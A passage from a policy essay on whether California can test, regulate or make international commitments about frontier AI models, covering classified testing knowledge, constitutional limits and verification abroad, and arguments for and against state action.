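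Access to classified information affects how well models can be tested. A team checking whether a model could help build a biological or nuclear weapon may need to know which details are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. State officials can receive clearances and briefings, but federal agencies decide what to tell them. CAISI's testing agreements with five leading developers cover national security risks, and a state auditor could not reproduce all of that work. If the administration dropped those tests, California could require companies to hire outside experts, but they might not know what the federal testers knew.

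California cannot regulate the armed forces, even when their suppliers are Californian. The Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations, so a Californian cap could not stop the Pentagon from training a model itself. An international agreement limited to commercial models would leave a large gap that only national governments could close.

Checking that another country is obeying a limit would be harder still. It could require inspectors in foreign data centres, records of chip sales and intelligence about hidden sites. Friendly governments might voluntarily give a state some of this access and information. A rival such as China would have no reason to accept inspectors from California, because the state could not give it access to American military or other federal sites in return.

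### Arguments for and against a state role

Supporters of state action mostly argue from the absence of federal law. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress seems unable to agree on rules that balance safety and innovation, and that state legislatures are filling the gap. Mowshowitz argues that telling states to wait for a federal bill is no longer credible. He endorses SB 27, but writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have worried too much about officials applying it badly or too aggressively.

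A second argument is that states produce evidence. CSIS considers them useful test beds, where the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law, and wants Congress to learn from the results. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*. They expect other governments to face the same questions, such as how to be confident that a company has tested a model properly before releasing it.

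The administration and parts of the industry argue that different state laws would burden companies and slow the country down. CSIS partly agrees, warning that small disagreements over definitions have blocked legislation before. It sees state experiments as a route to a national law, not a permanent substitute for one. OpenAI objected to Newsom in 2025 that a state lacks the security expertise to run some of the most important tests. That is a good reason for federal testing, but a much weaker reason to stop a state from collecting incident reports.

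None of these arguments addresses whether a state should take over an international AI commitment that the federal government has declined or abandoned. The legal writers who come closest, such as Hollis and Murthy, wrote about state agreements in general or the Quebec carbon market.

Some of the domestic arguments also change when a foreign government is involved. The test-bed argument becomes weaker. State experiments are useful partly because Congress can correct or replace them, but a foreign partner wants a promise that will last. The argument from California's position in the industry becomes stronger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called the state "the epicenter of global AI innovation", and a country worried about frontier models has an obvious reason to talk to the government that regulates most of the companies making them.
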